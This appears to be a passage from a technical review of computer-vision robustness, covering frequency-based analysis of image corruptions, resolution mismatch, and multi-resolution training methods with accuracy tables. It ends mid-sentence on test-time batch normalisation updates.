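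In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version, took the Fourier transform of the difference and averaged the strength of each frequency over many images. They use "high-frequency" relative to ordinary photographs, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies.

Reduced contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's mean brightness $m$, so that a value $x$ becomes $m + c(x - m)$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Every wave shrinks to the same fraction $c$ of its strength, so the low-frequency waves, which were the strongest, change the most in absolute terms. Apart from rounding, no information disappears, so any loss of accuracy comes from what the network learned.

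Fog adds a pale layer and weakens the contrast behind it. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate the layer with the diamond-square algorithm, which repeatedly fills in the midpoints of a grid, adding smaller random offsets at each finer scale. The broad patches are therefore much stronger than the fine ones, so fog, too, acts mainly on low frequencies.

Sensor noise affects all frequencies. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. If the noise in each of $N$ pixels is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, each Fourier coefficient is a sum of $N$ noise values multiplied by factors of magnitude one, so its variance is $N\sigma^2$ at every frequency. A photograph has little energy at high frequencies, so the noise easily exceeds the image signal there.

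Blur multiplies the amplitude of each wave in an image by a factor that falls as frequency rises. For a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels, the factor is $e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}$, where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With $s = 2$ and a 224-pixel image, a wave of 10 cycles across the image keeps 85% of its amplitude, one of 28 cycles keeps 29%, and one of 56 cycles keeps less than 1%.

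JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and represents each block as a weighted sum of 64 cosine patterns. The encoder divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns. A fine pattern with weight 13 and step 40 rounds to zero, while a coarse one with weight 57 and step 12 is decoded as 60. The encoder rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks may no longer match at their borders, which adds false edges every eight pixels.

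### Which frequencies do classifiers use?

Low and high spatial frequencies in an image both carry information about its class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only the lowest frequencies remained and the images looked like blobs of colour. It could exceed 50% with only high frequencies, which people can barely see.

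To find out which waves disturb a trained network, they added one wave at a time to every validation image and recorded the error. Each wave typically changed a pixel by about 0.07, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A normally trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves pushed its accuracy below 30%. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so results for one ResNet-50 may not apply to other networks.

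Yin and colleagues then compared this network with three variants. They trained one on images with added Gaussian noise and put a fixed filter in front of each of the other two. The low-pass filter keeps frequencies up to about 22 cycles across the image, and the high-pass filter removes only the very lowest ones. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Normal training | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
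|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| JPEG | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

Noise training raises accuracy on noisy images by almost 25 points and lowers it in fog by almost 10. The low-pass filter helps with noise, blur and pixelation but hurts in fog and at low contrast, and the high-pass filter does the reverse. Yin and colleagues' statement that a high-pass filter lowers accuracy on every corruption is true of their CIFAR-10 results but not of these ImageNet ones.

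JPEG compression doesn't fit the division into high- and low-frequency corruptions. Training with noise improves accuracy on JPEG images, but the low-pass filter lowers it by 9.4 points, compared with 5.4 on clean images. This may be because JPEG's rounding also disturbs the coarse patterns in each block, which are all the filtered network can use.

The low-pass filter leaves roughly as much detail as a 45-pixel image has, yet the network trained with this filter in front of it still classifies 70.8% of clean images correctly. This agrees with the earlier evidence from Touvron and colleagues that much of the accuracy loss at low resolution comes from mismatch with the training images rather than from lost detail.

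### Why resistance in one band can cost accuracy in another

Noise makes fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. Fog and low contrast disturb coarse structure. A normally trained network can still use the fine edges that remain visible through the fog.

Training a network on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption isn't enough to protect it against that corruption. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average spectrum as fog and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that low and high frequencies behave differently because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies and a network can ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure. A second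 reason may be that the average spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, and random noise with fog's spectrum doesn't fade the scene behind it as fog does.

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument. It splits an image $x$ into a low-frequency part $x_l$ and a high-frequency part $x_h$, and assumes that people see only $x_l$ while a convolutional network can use both. Because people supply the labels, the correct label for $x$ is also correct for $x_l$. But training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns in $x_h$.

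Suppose the network classifies an image $x$ correctly but gives a different label to $x_l$, the image without its high frequencies $x_h$. An attacker who may change the image by more than the distance between $x$ and $x_l$ can cause an error by removing $x_h$, so the network can't be both accurate and robust on this image. The proof is sound, but it covers only images of this kind and attacks large enough to remove all of $x_h$. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict average accuracy in fog or noise.

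Wang, Wu and colleagues showed the trade-off in experiments mostly on CIFAR-10. They smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained ResNet-18 so that the network responded less to fine detail. At the strongest smoothing, accuracy under a small attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, which is too large a loss for most uses.

They also trained networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on complete images. With the spectrum split at radius 12, the low-frequency network reached 75.2% and the high-frequency one 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. Yin and colleagues obtained 50% from high frequencies alone, but they filtered their test images in the same way as their training images. Networks can use fine detail to identify a class, but one trained only on fine detail may fail when images also contain coarse structure.

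Jeon and colleagues cite work by Wang, Wu and colleagues in support of their design but appear to reverse its argument. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that networks use high frequencies to gain accuracy, which makes them less robust. Jeon and colleagues write that capturing low frequencies raises accuracy while capturing high frequencies improves generalisation.

### Do corruption and low resolution act independently?

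A corruption can remove a larger share of accuracy at low resolution than at high resolution. In fog, an unchanged ConvNeXt-Tiny keeps 71% of its clean accuracy at 224 pixels. At 32 pixels, its clean accuracy is 34.5%, so keeping the same share would leave about 24% in fog, but Jeon and colleagues report 10.8%.

The same calculation for other corruptions gives a mixed picture. All the reported values are for resize-and-feed, in per cent.

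| Corruption | 224 px | 128 px, predicted / reported | 64 px, predicted / reported | 32 px, predicted / reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 58.4 | 54.7 / 52.3 | 45.9 / 31.9 | 24.4 / 10.8 |
| Brightness | 73.5 | 68.9 / 69.9 | 57.8 / 56.8 | 30.7 / 28.2 |
| Spatter | 62.6 | 58.7 / 58.9 | 49.2 / 44.1 | 26.2 / 22.9 |
| Saturation | 73.5 | 68.9 / 67.1 | 57.8 / 52.2 | 30.7 / 22.6 |
| Snow | 49.6 | 46.5 / 46.6 | 39.0 / 20.2 | 20.7 / 4.9 |
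| Contrast | 59.5 | 55.7 / 62.9 | 46.8 / 40.4 | 24.9 / 8.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.9 | 44.9 / 55.3 | 37.7 / 37.9 | 20.0 / 11.3 |
| Defocus blur | 43.2 | 40.5 / 48.3 | 34.0 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 10.0 |
| JPEG | 62.4 | 58.5 / 64.3 | 49.1 / 44.4 | 26.1 / 12.9 |

At every resolution tested, accuracy under brightness changes is close to what it would be if the corruption and the lower resolution acted independently. Under fog and snow, accuracy is far lower than this prediction at 64 pixels and below. For fog, the gap may be explained by the Fourier analysis. Fog disturbs the coarse structure of an image, and shrinking the image removes the fine detail that a network could still have used.

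The ResNet-50 trained with a low-pass filter provides a separate check. If losing detail and corruption lowered accuracy independently, its clean accuracy of 70.8% and the normal network's losses would imply accuracies of 53.1% in fog, 41.3% at low contrast and 41.7% with Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues measured 40.3%, 34.7% and 49.0%, so losing detail made fog and low contrast more harmful than expected, and noise less harmful. Because this network trained with the filter in place, the results show the direction of the effect but not its size for an unchanged classifier.

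### Shrinking can remove noise

In the table, accuracy under Gaussian noise is 47.9% at 224 pixels but 55.3% at 128, so lowering the resolution seems to help, even though it removes detail. A possible explanation is that downsampling averages the noise. The mean of $n$ independent noise values with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If each new pixel is the mean of a $k \times k$ block of old ones, then $n = k^2$ and the noise falls to $\sigma/k$.

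Shrinking an image from 224 to 128 pixels gives $k = 1.75$, so about 57% of the noise amplitude remains. The smaller image has only about a third of the Fourier modes, so it keeps about a third of the noise energy but most of the photograph's energy, which lies at low frequencies. On clean images, the same change in resolution lowers ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy by only 5.2 points, a loss that the reduction in noise could outweigh.

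How much noise resizing removes depends on the software. Some routines average over more pixels as the image shrinks, but plain bilinear interpolation mixes at most four neighbouring pixels, however small the new image is.

| Shrinking from 224 px to | Noise left with full averaging | Noise left with plain bilinear interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 128 px | 57% | 66% |
| 64 px | 29% | 63% |
| 32 px | 14% | 100% |

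The last entry arises because 224 is exactly seven times 32, so in common implementations each new sample falls on the centre of a single old pixel, without any averaging. Jeon and colleagues don't specify which kind of bilinear interpolation they used. The plain kind would fit the rise at 128 pixels and could contribute to the low 11.3% at 32.

Averaging can't explain the whole table, because accuracy also rises at 128 pixels for defocus blur and reduced contrast, which add no independent pixel noise to average away. At 32 pixels, accuracy is between 4.9% and 14.5% for all 15 corruptions in the appendix, but between 10.8% and 28.2% for the four in the paper's main text. The clearest anomaly is JPEG, which scores 12.9% in the appendix. Most JPEG damage is too fine to show in a 32-pixel image, so accuracy should be near the clean 34.5%. The appendix images were probably processed differently,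 or the values are wrong. The appendix also lists 81.0% for pixelation at 64 pixels, which must be a misprint because clean images score only 64.9%. The appendix's 32-pixel values are therefore weak evidence about how resolution and corruption interact.

Averaging can only have helped if the images were corrupted before they were shrunk, and Jeon and colleagues don't state the order. They probably started from the ready-made ImageNet-C images, which would mean the corruption came first. But Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply a 64-pixel version, for which the corruption is generated at that smaller size.

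Tests that corrupt an image before shrinking it may underestimate the effect of noise on small objects, because a real camera works in a different order. Fog and defocus affect the light before it reaches the sensor, the sensor divides the light into pixels and adds noise to each, and compression comes last. If a distant animal spans only 30 pixels, each pixel has its full share of noise, and no later shrinking averages it out. Enlarging the picture to 224 pixels turns the noise into soft blotches at the same low frequencies as the animal's remaining detail. A sensor with fewer but larger pixels does better, because a pixel seven times as wide collects 49 times as much light, which reduces relative shot noise by a factor of seven. Electronic noise from reading out each pixel doesn't fall in the same way.

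### How do current models do on ImageNet-C?

Large encoders have substantially reduced errors on ImageNet-C. *DINOv2* (2023) compares models by training a linear classifier on frozen features at 224 pixels. Its largest model has an ImageNet-C error score of 28.2, against 54.4 for its smallest and 45.3 for OpenCLIP ViT-G/14, trained on LAION-2B. Its successor, *DINOv3*, claims the best result on ImageNet-C in a comparison that includes three other very large encoders, ViT-22B, SigLIP 2 and PE.

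Severe noise remains difficult. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. Of the 19 corruptions, only these two consistently lowered accuracy across several encoders. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object altogether.

Factors other than model size also affect robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. It also describes a study in which corruption drew CLIP's features closer together, both within and between classes, making the classes harder to separate. Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), a small Vision Transformer pretrained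 on ImageNet-21K averaged 58.0% on ImageNet-C. Fine-tuning it on variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, reduced this to between 48.5% and 56.8%.

### Does ImageNet-C still test models trained on web images?

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant their benchmark to measure performance on corruptions that a model has not seen in training. They discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. This rule is hard to apply to training sets collected from the web, because they contain foggy, blurred and compressed photographs that nobody added on purpose.

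Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on large collections of web images. They searched LAION, one such collection, and easily found pictures resembling the benchmark's corruptions. They then built six distortions that rarely occur online. These replace an image with a mosaic of other pictures, redraw it in bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, cover it with shapes or stickers, or alter its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat, so that people can take the same test.

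The new images were further from LAION in feature space than ImageNet-C was (about 70, compared with 40). Models also differed far more on the new test.

| Model or observer | Clean ImageNet, % | LAION-C, % |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, 560 px | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, CLIP training on LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP training on LAION | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 81.2 | 19.9 |
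| GPT-4o (2024) | – | 54.1 |
| Best of 19 people | – | 55.2 |
| Average of 19 people | – | 47.0 |

These results support the claim that ImageNet-C has become easy for large models, but they don't show that prior exposure is the cause. Li and colleagues use difficulty as one sign of novelty, but a distortion can also be difficult because it hides the object. Their stickers cover about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest. They also adjusted the strongest levels until either people or a ViT-B could only guess. Fine-tuning a model on the distortions raised its accuracy on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, but its accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to only 67.4%, so some of the remaining errors are probably due to missing information. The feature distance comes from a CLIP encoder, whose training affects what counts as similar.

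The comparison in *DINOv2* also suggests that exposure alone isn't sufficient for low error on corrupted images. OpenCLIP learned from about two billion web images but had a much higher ImageNet-C error than the largest DINOv2 model, which learned from 142 million. The two models also differ in training method, so exposure may still matter.

Li and colleagues' strongest point is that a high ImageNet-C score from a web-trained model is poor evidence that the model will handle corruptions that were absent from its training data. The score is good evidence that the model can handle ordinary fog or compression, which may be all that a user needs. The rankings of 40 models on the two benchmarks were still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.66, which means that roughly five out of six pairs of models were in the same order on both.

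The objection applies much less to the ConvNeXt-Tiny in Jeon and colleagues' tests, which was trained only on ImageNet-1k. Its training still included changes similar to some of the corruptions, because the TorchVision recipe uses TrivialAugment, which randomly alters brightness, contrast and colour, among other things. This may help to explain why the unchanged network keeps 89% of its accuracy under the brightness and saturation corruptions but only 58% under Gaussian noise.

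## What do retraining and multi-resolution training achieve, and at what cost?

Adapting a trained network to a new resolution takes the least computation when only its last layers are retrained. Touvron and colleagues update only the classifier and final batch normalisation layer of a ResNet-50. They reuse the ImageNet training images, but resize and crop them as in testing, so objects also appear at their test-time size. The adaptation takes 60 passes through the data, half as many as the original training. Each pass is also faster, because the software computes gradients only for the last layers. At 224 pixels, an image takes 0.29 milliseconds in adaptation and 1.57 in full training.

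| Trained at | Used at | Last layers adapted | Hours on one GPU | Top-1 accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | no | 111.8 | 73.3 |
| 224 | 224 | no | 133.9 | 77.0 |
| 384 | 384 | no | 348.5 | 78.2 |
| 128 | 224 | yes | 124.1 | 77.1 |
| 224 | 384 | yes | 151.5 | 79.0 |

The measured batch times agree with these totals. At 384 pixels, a batch of 32 images takes 130.6 milliseconds, so 120 passes of 80,080 batches each take about 349 hours.

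Training at 128 pixels and adapting to 224 saves only 7% of the time. A 128-pixel image needs about a third of the arithmetic of a 224-pixel one, but training on it takes only 17% less time, probably because fixed overheads take up much of the GPU's time on each small batch. Batch times at 128 pixels also varied by about 10%, which is more than the 7% saving.

At 384 pixels, adaptation saves much more time, 197 hours, and the adapted network is 0.8 points more accurate than the one trained at 384. This is partly because the network trained at 384 is also tested at 384, where objects look smaller than they did in training. When that network is adapted to 480 pixels, it also reaches 79.0%.

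### Three resolutions, one trained network or several

Suppose an application needs to classify images at 128, 224 and 384 pixels. Training a separate network for each size takes 111.8 + 133.9 + 348.5 = 594.2 hours. The next table compares this with options that take less training time, using the same measurements. Touvron and colleagues didn't time adaptation to 128 pixels, so the third row assumes it takes no longer than adaptation to 224.

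| Option | Hours | 128 px | 224 px | 384 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks, each trained at its own size | 594 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| One network trained at 224, unchanged | 134 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| Trained at 224, adapted to 128 and 384 | at most 164 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Trained at 128, adapted to 224 and 384 | 142 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 74.8 |
| Trained at 128 and at 224, the second adapted to 384 | 263 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 |

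The last option equals or beats the three separate networks at every size and takes 44% of the training time. Adaptation also needs little storage, because all versions of an adapted network share their earlier layers. Each new size adds little more than a classifier of about 2 million weights, which is 8% of the weights in a ResNet-50.

Adapting a network to larger images works much better than adapting it to smaller ones. At 128 pixels, adaptation recovers only 2.3 of the 7.9 points that separate the unchanged 224-pixel network from one trained at 128. Most of the gain from adaptation comes from retraining the classifier. At 384 pixels, this alone gives 78.9%, and also retraining the normalisation layer raises the figure to 79.0%.

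The method also works on bigger networks. The accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 with 829 million parameters rose from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320. That of PNASNet-5-Large, a network found by automated search, rose from 82.7% at 331 pixels to 83.7% at 480, though this required retraining its last three blocks. But larger inputs increase the computation needed for every later classification. A ResNet-50 performs 4.1 billion multiply-add operations on a 224-pixel image and 12.2 billion on a 384-pixel one.

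### One convolutional network for five sizes

For small images, the early layers also need to learn from small images. Wang and colleagues do this in their Resolution Switchable Networks. They crop each training image once, resize the crop to 96, 128, 160, 192 and 224 pixels, and train one network on all five versions. The convolution filters and the classifier are the same for every size, but each size has its own batch normalisation values. If $y_s$ is a channel's value at resolution $s$, the layer computes

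$$y'_s = \gamma_s\,\frac{y_s-\mu_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_s ,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the mean and variance stored for that resolution, $\gamma_s$ and $\beta_s$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At test time, the software selects the set of values that matches the input size. In MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, separate values gave 1.7 points more than shared ones at 224 pixels and 2.3 points more at 96.

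Wang and colleagues then add distillation, which trains a network to reproduce a better set of predictions. They combine the class scores $z_s$ from the five image sizes into a weighted average, $z_0 = \sum_s \alpha_s z_s$, and learn the weights $\alpha_s$ during training. In ResNet-50, the scores from 224-pixel images received a weight of 0.32, and those from 96-pixel images only 0.02. At each size, the network learns to match both this average and the predictions from all larger sizes.

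The table gives the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Input size | Five separate networks | 224-pixel network alone | Shared filters | Shared filters and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| 192 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 160 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| 128 | 73.5 | 66.8 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| 96 | 70.7 | 54.9 | 70.2 | 72.7 |

One network with 24.6 million parameters thus outperforms five separate networks with 121.9 million in total. At 160 pixels, it is also more accurate than the separate 224-pixel network and uses half the arithmetic per image.

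Training the single network takes as much computation as training the five separate networks for the same number of passes. Either way, one pass over all five versions of an image takes 11.4 billion multiply-adds, compared with 4.1 billion for the 224-pixel version alone. The method does save storage and the time needed to switch between networks.

Some of the improvement comes from distillation and extra views of each image, and would occur without multiple resolutions. Wang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 by replacing the five sizes with five different crops at one size. Accuracy at 224 pixels rose from 71.0% to 72.1%, about half the gain from the full method, which reached 73.1%.

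The network also stays accurate at sizes between those used in training, for which Wang and colleagues interpolate linearly between the normalisation values of the two nearest training sizes. They also compare their ResNet-50 with that of Touvron and colleagues, who adapted the last layers separately to each size.

| Method | 64 px | 128 px | 224 px | 288 px | 384 px | 448 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
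| Last layers adapted to each size | 41.7 | 67.7 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| Trained on 96 to 224 pixels together | 61.1 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 77.4 | 75.8 |

The comparison is reasonably fair, since the two groups' ordinary 224-pixel networks have almost the same accuracy (77.0% and 77.1%). Even at 64 pixels, a size it was not trained on, the multi-resolution network is only 2.1 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained entirely at 64. Above about 300 pixels, adapting the last layers works better.

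### Positions and patches in transformers

In a standard vision transformer, the position vectors and the weights that turn each patch into a token (the list of numbers that later layers process) depend on the size of the input or the patches.

Better position information alone prevents much of the accuracy loss at image sizes not used in training. *ResFormer* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calculates this information from sine and cosine waves that span the image, whatever its size, and refines it with a small convolution. A second convolution inside each attention layer adds information about neighbouring patches. The next table compares ResFormer with DeiT-S, a standard small transformer trained on ImageNet-1k.

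| Network and training sizes | 96 px | 128 px | 224 px | 384 px | 640 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, 224 | 17.6 | 67.0 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 63.9 |
| ResFormer-S, 224 | 57.8 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ResFormer-S, 128, 160 and 224 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 80.7 |

At 96 pixels, the new position information adds 40 points, and multi-resolution training adds another 16. The first two networks received the same amount of image detail in training and testing, so most of DeiT-S's collapse at 96 pixels isn't due to lost detail.

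*Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler scheme in its model, NaViT. The model learns one set of vectors for horizontal positions and another for vertical positions, and adds the two that apply to each patch. A 14×14 grid then needs 28 vectors instead of 196. A wide image may combine rows and columns that never occurred together in training, but each has usually occurred separately. In a test with training sizes from 160 to 352 pixels, this scheme generalised better to other sizes than learning a separate vector for every combination.

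Another approach is to vary the patch size, which controls the number of patches. *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) trains one transformer on 240-pixel images, choosing at random at each step from ten patch sizes between 8 and 48 pixels, so an image is split into anywhere from 25 to 900 patches. Smaller patches give higher accuracy but need much more computation.

A patch $x$ becomes a token through inner products $\langle x,\omega\rangle$ with learned weights $\omega$ of the same shape. Doubling the width of both the patch and the weights would make each product about four times as large, because it then sums four times as many terms. Beyer and colleagues avoid this by choosing new weights $\hat\omega$ that leave the product unchanged. If the matrix $B$ enlarges a patch, the solution is

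$$\hat\omega = B(B^{\mathsf T}B)^{-1}\omega, \qquad \langle Bx,\hat\omega\rangle = x^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T}B(B^{\mathsf T}B)^{-1}\omega = \langle x,\omega\rangle .$$

For example, let $B$ repeat each pixel of a two-pixel patch, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(a, a, b, b)$. Then $B^{\mathsf T}B$ is twice the identity matrix, and the weights $(u, v)$ become $(u/2, u/2, v/2, v/2)$. The dot product of the patch and the weights is $au + bv$ before and after resizing.

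One FlexiViT matched two ordinary transformers, one trained for 16-pixel patches and the other for 30-pixel patches, each at its own patch size, and outperformed them at all other sizes. It also reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning. After Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k with an 8×8 grid of patches, it reached 81.8% accuracy on that grid and 85.3% on a 24×24 grid without further training.

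However, changing a model's patch size can't restore detail that an image lacks. Giving a small image smaller patches is almost the same calculation as resize-and-feed. Enlarging a patch $x$ with a linear resize $B$ and then applying the weights $\omega$ gives $\langle Bx,\omega\rangle$. This equals $\langle x,B^{\mathsf T}\omega\rangle$, which applies a smaller set of weights to the original patch. The two methods differ only where interpolation mixes pixels from neighbouring patches. Flexible patches can therefore save the work of enlarging an image, but on their own they should give roughly the same accuracy.

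### What does multi-resolution training cost a transformer?

Training compute depends mainly on whether the network processes every image at every size. The multi-resolution version of ResFormer processes each image at 128, 160 and 224 pixels in the same training step. A consistency loss also trains the features of each smaller version to match those of the next larger one. The three versions contain 64, 100 and 196 patches, or 360 in total, so each step processes about 1.8 times as many patches as a step at 224 pixels alone.

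Tian and colleagues also tried a cheaper schedule, in which each batch has only one of the three sizes.

| Training of ResFormer-S | Patches per image | 128 px | 160 px | 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks | 64, 100 or 196 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 80.8 |
| One network, one size per batch | 120 on average | 75.7 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| One network, all sizes at once | 360 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
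| The same with the consistency loss | 360 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 82.2 |

The paper describes the one-size-per-batch schedule as worse than single-resolution training, but in its results the schedule is worse only at 224 pixels, by 0.5 points, and is slightly better at the other two sizes. One network can therefore nearly replace three, and training it takes fewer patches per image than training at 224 pixels alone. For a user with a small training budget, this may be the most attractive option in the table.

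The more accurate version still beat the single-resolution ResFormer-S by 0.83 points when training time was about the same. Tian and colleagues cut its training from 300 passes to 200, which took about as long as 300 passes at 224 pixels alone.

Dehghani and colleagues train NaViT at multiple resolutions to reduce compute. Most training pipelines resize every image to the same square because transformers usually process patch sequences of equal length. NaViT packs patches from several images into one sequence and uses a mask to prevent attention between patches of different images. For each image, the researchers draw a side length $r$ between 64 and 256 pixels and scale the image to a total of $r^2$ pixels, keeping its aspect ratio.

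With 16-pixel patches, the average image has about 112 patches, compared with 196 for a 224-pixel square. Training also randomly drops some patches. The larger models fit an average of 4.88 images into each 256-patch sequence, or about 52 patches per image. With the same computation, NaViT-L/16 processed 19 billion training images, compared with 4 billion for the ordinary ViT-L/16.

Most of its advantage comes from these extra images. After training on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of labelled images, ViT-L/16 reached 73.9% on ImageNet, and NaViT-L/16 reached 73.6% with a quarter of the computation. The paper gives computation in "TPU hours", but the largest value, 9.8 × 10¹², would be more than a billion years, so only the ratios are usable.

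At a fixed training budget, NaViT models trained on a range of resolutions matched or beat models trained at one resolution, even when tested at that resolution. After fine-tuning on sizes from 64 to 512 pixels, one model performed as well as several models fine-tuned for single sizes. Reducing images to 256 patches still lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.3 points relative to larger inputs. Reducing them to 128 patches lowered it by about 1 point, and accuracy fell steeply below that.

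Training FlexiViT with random patch sizes takes slightly more compute than training with a fixed size of 16 pixels, because the ten sizes average 273 patches per image, compared with 225. The strongest version also learns from a transformer with 8-pixel patches, which has to process every training image too.

More recent encoders combine these ideas. SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, has a version called NaFlex that accepts several sequence lengths and roughly preserves each image's aspect ratio. It trains at a fixed resolution until a lengthened final phase, when it learns from sequences of 128 to 1,024 patches. Meta's DINOv3 also adds a short phase with mixed image sizes after its main training, and it calculates positions from relative coordinates that are randomly rescaled during training. Both models do most of their training at a fixed resolution, which limits the extra computation.

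### Training against corruptions

The equivalent remedy for corruptions is to alter the training images. But training a network to handle one corruption can make it worse at handling another. For example, training on noisy images can lower accuracy on foggy ones.

AugMix, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, tries to avoid this by mixing many mild changes. It passes an image $x$ through several short chains of operations, such as rotation and shearing, and blends the results with the original:

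$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i} w_i\,T_i(x) .$$

Here $T_i$ is one chain, the weights $w_i$ are random and sum to one, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method leaves out operations that overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions. It also makes two mixed versions of each image and penalises the network when its predictions for these and the original disagree. Processing three versions of each image roughly triples the computation per training step. The penalty resembles ResFormer's consistency loss, except that the versions differ in appearance instead of size. The later method PixMix blends training images with fractals and other synthetic patterns.

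Such methods reduce error on ImageNet-C. For example, training a ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment lowers its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 53.6. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through randomly altered image-processing networks.

Multi-resolution training is no substitute for this. Tian and colleagues measured the mCE of their transformers, where lower is better.

| Network | Training sizes | mCE on ImageNet-C |
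|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 224 | 54.6 |
| ResFormer-S | 224 | 52.3 |
| ResFormer-S | 128, 160 and 224 | 51.0 |
| DeiT-B | 224 | 48.5 |
| ResFormer-B | 128, 160 and 224 | 48.8 |

In the small model, the architecture accounts for 2.3 points of the improvement on corrupted images and multi-resolution training for only 1.3. The larger ResFormer is no better than DeiT-B on corrupted images, although its new position information and multi-resolution training together raise accuracy on 96-pixel images to 75.9%, compared with 27.9% for DeiT-B. Multi-resolution training thus did little to help these networks with noise, blur or fog.

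At the second-largest training budget, with equal computation, NaViT scored 67.9% on ImageNet-A and an ordinary transformer scored 57.6%. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. The gap isn't evidence of resistance to corruption, because the photographs are unaltered. Dehghani and colleagues attribute much of the gap to long, narrow images whose important parts lie outside the central crop.

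### Updating normalisation at test time

Some corruptions, like changes of resolution, shift the means and standard deviations of a network's activations, so they no longer match the values stored in its batch normalisation layers. Measuring these values again on the corrupted test images partly corrects for such corruptions without retraining. This requires no labels or gradients, and at most one extra pass through the network.

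Reduced contrast shows why this can work. It changes each pixel from $x$ to $m + c(x-m)$, where $m$ is the image's mean brightness. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum, so its response changes from $h$ to $ch + k$, where $k$ depends on $m$ and the filter. If all images had the same mean brightness, the new mean response would be $c\mu + k$ and the new standard deviation $c\sigma$. Normalising with these values gives

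$$\frac{(ch+k)-(c\mu+k)}{c\sigma} = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is exactly the clean result. Real images differ in brightness, so the correction is only approximate. Noise is harder to correct, because it adds random variation to each response. Normalisation can restore the overall spread, but it can't separate the noise from the picture.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 by updating its normalisation statistics. The same update reduced the mCE of the network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment from 53.6 to 45.4, so augmentation and normalisation updates can be combined.

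A reliable estimate needs several images with the same corruption. If only a few are available, the stored mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$ can be combined with the mean $\mu_{\text{new}}$ of $n$ test images:

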